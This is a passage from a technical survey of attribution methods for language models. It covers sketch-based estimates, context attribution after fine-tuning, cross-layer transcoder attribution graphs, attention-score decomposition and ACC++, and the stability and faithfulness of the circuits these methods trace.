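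Stability requires the higher terms to shrink quickly. For every B > 0 and every order r, the size of all the order-r terms together, including interactions, must be at most α(B)/Bʳ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is then within ε × α(4) of the true effect, and the number of runs is at most proportional to

(√log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

For a fixed δ, no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

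However, the constants are large. For ε = 1/16 and 99% confidence, the settings in the proof require about 19,500 runs, so removing tokens one by one takes fewer runs on any prompt with fewer tokens than that. Each sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary run. The method may need far fewer sketches in practice, but the only experiment was small. Liaw and colleagues, who describe it as a proof of concept, used Llama-3.2-1B and a single prompt with 12 paragraphs. They calculated the exact effect of the paragraph containing the answer. For the other paragraphs, the estimated size of the terms fell over the first four orders, as stability requires.

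The guarantee covers only the effects of removing one token at a time, so even perfect estimates could miss an answer that appears twice in the prompt.

### When the model already knows the answer

A source can also score low because the model learned the same information in training, as with the default rules in few-shot prompts. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, published in July 2026, studied this by comparing language models before and after fine-tuning on cybersecurity texts. The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each came with three relevant passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts the model had not seen, combined in random order into one document.

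Four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, ranked the passages for the original and fine-tuned versions of each model. The two versions' rankings scored between 0.34 and 0.56 for similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical and agreement at the top counts most. We calculate that two random orders of six passages would score about 0.32, so some of the rankings agreed barely more than random orders would.

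The study requires a faithful method to rank passages consistently, because a passage supports the answer equally well whether or not the model has already learned its content. But if fine-tuning made a passage unnecessary, a lower score correctly describes its effect on the new model. Random removals and other small changes to the model can also reorder the passages. Fine-tuning a second copy on unrelated texts would show how much of the change came from learning the passages' content.

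The study also tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish the two kinds of passage, with questions that only the fine-tuned model could answer without the document. All four methods were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best result was 52%. The scores therefore can't be used to identify where a passage came from, but they may still be right about influence, since a model may still rely on a passage that it saw in training.

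Even before fine-tuning, a passage could be useful without being necessary. In Qwen3-32B, ContextCite's top passage alone provided 57% of the accuracy gain from the full document. Removing that passage and keeping the rest lost 7% of the gain, so the other passages must have contained much of the same information.

### What a citation of a source means

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish corroborative citations, which identify sources that support a statement, from contributive citations, which identify sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence contributed to the statement without supporting it. A document can also support a statement that the model would have written without it.

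Asking a model where its answer came from doesn't settle whether it used the document. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer simple factual questions with a one-sentence document in the prompt, then say whether each answer came from "context" or "knowledge". After the model answered but before it reported the source, they changed some of its stored attention keys and values. Removing or replacing the document's keys and values never changed the report. When they replaced the keys and values of the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document, the report always changed to match that run.

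The report therefore depends on what the model stored while answering, not only on checking the document again. Afendulev and colleagues couldn't tell whether the stored information records that the document was relevant or that the model used it. They also included only runs in which the model had initially given the expected answer and report.

In their prompts, when a document stated that the capital of France is Paris, the models answered "Paris" and reported "context". They also answered "Paris" when the document was about snow, so deleting the first document would probably have left the answer unchanged. But when the document gave the capital as Tokyo, they answered "Tokyo", following their instructions to use relevant documents. Changing what the document says therefore reveals a dependence that a deletion test would miss.

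## Explaining why an attention head looked where it did

In the river prompt, a researcher could show that the letter M reached the readout position through a particular attention head and still not know why that head attended to position 3 instead of position 7. Most attribution maps don't explain this because they score only the information that moved, while where a head attends depends on how well its query and key vectors match. The attribution graphs that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in March 2025 leave this out by design. Later methods try to fill the gap by attributing the attention score itself.

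### A replacement model with frozen attention

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of learned units called features. Few features are active on any one token, and many correspond to something we can name, such as the city of Dallas. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

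a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, with the sum running over all layers k ≤ ℓ.

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and E and D are learned matrices. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back in as fixed "error nodes". They also freeze every attention pattern and normalization factor at its value in the original run. On that prompt, the result then has exactly the same output as the model, and the direct influence of one feature on another is linear:

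contribution of feature s to feature t = a_s × w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} adds up all the frozen routes between the two. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1.2, and halving its activation removes exactly half of that. A plain gradient is therefore exact for each connection, and IG with a zero baseline would give the same number, because there is no softmax left to saturate.

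Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The paper also reports signs of a shortcut alongside these two steps.

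They tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the ones that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is a form of activation patching that replaces a group of features instead of a whole activation.

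The swap is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state. But information about Dallas also had to reach the final token, and the graph doesn't explain the attention that moved it there.

### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects "Sally" features at the first mention directly to the output, but it doesn't show that the heads attended there because "Aunt" came just before that "Sally". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows option B, but it doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

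The intervention tests can't expose this gap, because they also keep the attention patterns fixed. A word that matters only because it directs attention will seem unimportant. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect is on attention.

They also measured how much of the MLPs' computation the features miss:

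- When the largest transcoder for the research model ran without error nodes, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.
- In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens, and the rest from error nodes. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for each step, was 0.80.
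- The 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Graphs of smaller models can score higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for this method, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on the same two graph scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. But these scores only measure how well the features replace the MLPs. The attention patterns come from the original model, so a graph could score 1 on both without explaining why any head attended where it did. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published examples from those successes.

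### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In a head's score, q(t) · k(i)/√d, both vectors are linear functions of the residual stream, leaving aside normalization and position encoding. Suppose the residual stream is a sum of features, Σ a_m f_m at the readout position t and Σ b_n g_n at position i, where a and b are activations and f and g are directions. Multiplying out gives

s(t, i) = Σ a_m b_n × (f_m · Ω g_n)/√d, with the sum running over all pairs m, n,

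where Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to one feature at the readout position and one at the position it attends to.

In the river prompt, we assumed that a head gives M a score of 4, K a score of 2 and everything else 0. These scores could arise if the readout position has the features "asks about river" with an activation of 2 and "expects a letter" with an activation of 1. M has "belongs to river" with an activation of 1 and "is a letter" with an activation of 2. K also has "is a letter" with an activation of 2, but it belongs to "stone". Each matching pair of features has a strength of 1, and all other pairs have a strength of 0.

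| Pair of features | Share of M's score | Share of K's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Asks about river" and "belongs to river" | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 |
| "Expects a letter" and "is a letter" | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 |

Both pairs contribute 2 to M's score, but only the river pair favours M over K. If we remove the river pair, M's attention weight falls from 0.78 to 0.32. If we remove the letter pair instead, it falls only to 0.45, because K's score also drops by 2.

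In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this decomposition to Haiku. They obtained the features by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. With features at every layer, a connection in the graph can pass through only one attention head at a time, so they could calculate how much each head contributed to it. The disadvantage is that connections through MLPs are no longer linear.

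In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads matched features for names, and more specifically for names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had earlier copied information about "Aunt" to "Sally" by matching first names with the titles before them. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names of aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

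In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. Error nodes prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the model had identified the correct option.

They also asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and the same question with "red". They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. In both prompts, similar features on "banana" fed into the judgement, but different heads carried them. "Yellow" and "banana" together raised the scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another, while "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed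 the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention would show that "banana" contributes in both cases, but not why the answers differ.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for matching features without starting from a particular graph. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, they split the query-key space into a few interpretable parts and attribute high attention scores to features that align within them.

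### Gaining attention because a rival lost it

An attention score of 4 doesn't determine the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but have to search by hand for the competing positions that mattered. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by applying integrated gradients to the attention weight.

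Let z_j be the score of position j and p_s the attention weight that the softmax gives position s. The derivatives of p_s are

∂p_s/∂z_s = p_s(1 − p_s) and ∂p_s/∂z_j = −p_s p_j for every other position j.

The second derivative is negative, so lowering a rival's score raises p_s even if z_s stays the same. Now let c_i(j) be the amount that contribution i adds to the score of position j. Franco and colleagues scale all scores together from zero to their real values, with α going from 0 to 1. At α = 0 every position has the same weight, so the baseline is a head that spreads its attention evenly. Multiplying the derivatives by the contributions and adding them up along the path gives

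IG_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(α) × [c_i(s) − Σ_j p_j(α) c_i(j)] dα.

The term in brackets is the contribution to position s minus the attention-weighted average contribution to all positions. Anything that raises every score equally therefore gets no credit. In the river example, M's weight rises from 0.10 under even attention to 0.78. The river pair receives 0.40 of this 0.68 increase and the letter pair 0.28, although both add 2 to M's score.

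A head can attend more to one position because the score of a rival position fell. Suppose positions M and K both start with a score of 0. One contribution adds 2 to both scores, and another subtracts 2 from K alone. M ends with a score of 2 and K with 0, so M's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.88. IG assigns the whole increase of 0.38 to the contribution that lowered K's score. A list of what contributed to M's score would include only the first contribution, which didn't change M's weight. Similarly, the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit help "Mary" by steering attention away from "John".

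In the full method, ACC++, each candidate is what one earlier component wrote along one direction that the head's queries or keys can use. Franco and colleagues find these directions with a singular value decomposition of Ω, which gives matched pairs of query and key directions. They rank the candidates by IG and remove them one at a time, starting with the highest, recomputing the attention weight until the weight falls below a threshold. One of their settings gives a threshold of 0.25 for ten positions. If we treat the two feature pairs as candidates, removing the river pair leaves M's weight at 0.32, so the method removes the letter pair too and adds both to the circuit. It then repeats this for the newly found heads. The method needs only one run of the model, with no replacement model or corrupted prompt.

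On indirect-object prompts in Gemma-2 2B, an earlier version of the method that ignored the softmax produced circuits with 7,086 connections on average, compared with 215 for ACC++. Every selected set of signals lowers the attention weight below the threshold by construction, so this drop doesn't show that the signals matter for the answer. Franco and colleagues tested that separately and found that changing the selected signals affected performance more than changing random ones.

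An ACC++ trace of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B shows that an MLP in layer 17 adds information to the final token that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas". This head moves "Austin" to the final token. Unlike the graph for Haiku, the trace contains no explicit "Texas" step. The two models may work differently, or ACC++ may have missed a step from Dallas to Texas to Austin inside the MLPs, because it doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. Attribution graphs with frozen attention do trace through MLPs, but they don't show why a head attended where it did.

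Franco and colleagues used one language model to label the signals and another to judge the labels. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a label that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random text, but only 31% did in Gemma-2 2B. The explanations of individual steps in the Dallas trace are therefore tentative.

### From one prompt to a mechanism

An attribution graph describes a single run. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations compare it to an execution trace, the record of what a program did on one input. It can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To count as an explanation of the mechanism, a graph should predict what happens on new prompts and under interventions that the researchers chose in advance. It should also stay the same when rewording the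 prompt doesn't change the computation.

Some of the findings carry over to other models. The same group reports that several independent implementations reproduced many of Anthropic's results in small open models. *ADAG* (2026), a method for describing attribution graphs automatically, notes that separate studies found very similar two-step circuits for the Dallas question in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. People interpreted the graphs in both studies, so their expectations could have contributed to the agreement.

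For the intervention tests, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups of features before measuring any effects, but they didn't formally preregister hypotheses or use blinded comparisons. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, tried a range of layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. Some agreement is also automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to the layer of the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence, since the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

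More systematic tests gave mixed results. In the 18-layer model, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original and the replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore describe each step accurately but predict the effect of a long chain of steps poorly.

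In one arithmetic example, a plausible prediction failed. Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two routes may well exist, but this account of how the model computes the last digit is too simple.

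Stability is harder to judge, because a paraphrase can change the computation. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small and found two groups, which differed by the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, so a name mover attends to it. When the correct name comes first, the same name mover relies on more general cues. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

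These differences could be real or come from the tracing method. One could test this by suppressing the "second item" signal in GPT-2 on both kinds of prompt. If the account is right, the model should fail only when the correct name comes second.

Learned features add another source of instability. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so two graphs can have different nodes even if the model does the same thing. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports more stable graphs for concept probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's internal states. These graphs shared a core of features across prompts. The study also reports an overlap of about 0.9 between neighbouring layers on the same prompt, from the intermediate layers onward, but this doesn't measure stability under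 paraphrase.

### Shortcuts in the replacement model

A more fundamental criticism is that the replacement model may produce the same output as the original model through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which also appeared as a post about a one-week research sprint, demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Its first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

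The training objective favours such shortcuts because it penalizes each feature according to the combined length of the vectors it writes. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four features that each write one such vector to a single layer have a total of 4. So the penalty is often smaller when an early feature writes to later layers than when the transcoder learns the intermediate steps.

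In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders that write only to their own layer did not have this imbalance. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

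Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged the risk. In one of their examples, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph hides this. They accepted the risk because the graphs are easier to read, with an average path length of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, and because less of the influence comes from error nodes. For the Dallas prompt, the criticism casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the "Texas" step. A transcoder that skips steps would be more likely to omit a real "Texas" step than to add a false one, and replacing "Texas" with California changed the original model's answer.

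Readers of the post questioned how much the skipped steps matter. One argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and suggested testing the small network on values other than true and false. The researchers liked the test but replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently. For example, one might multiply by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. IG at the input would give both circuits the same scores. To distinguish them, a researcher has to change an intermediate result, such as a partial sum, and check whether the answer changes.
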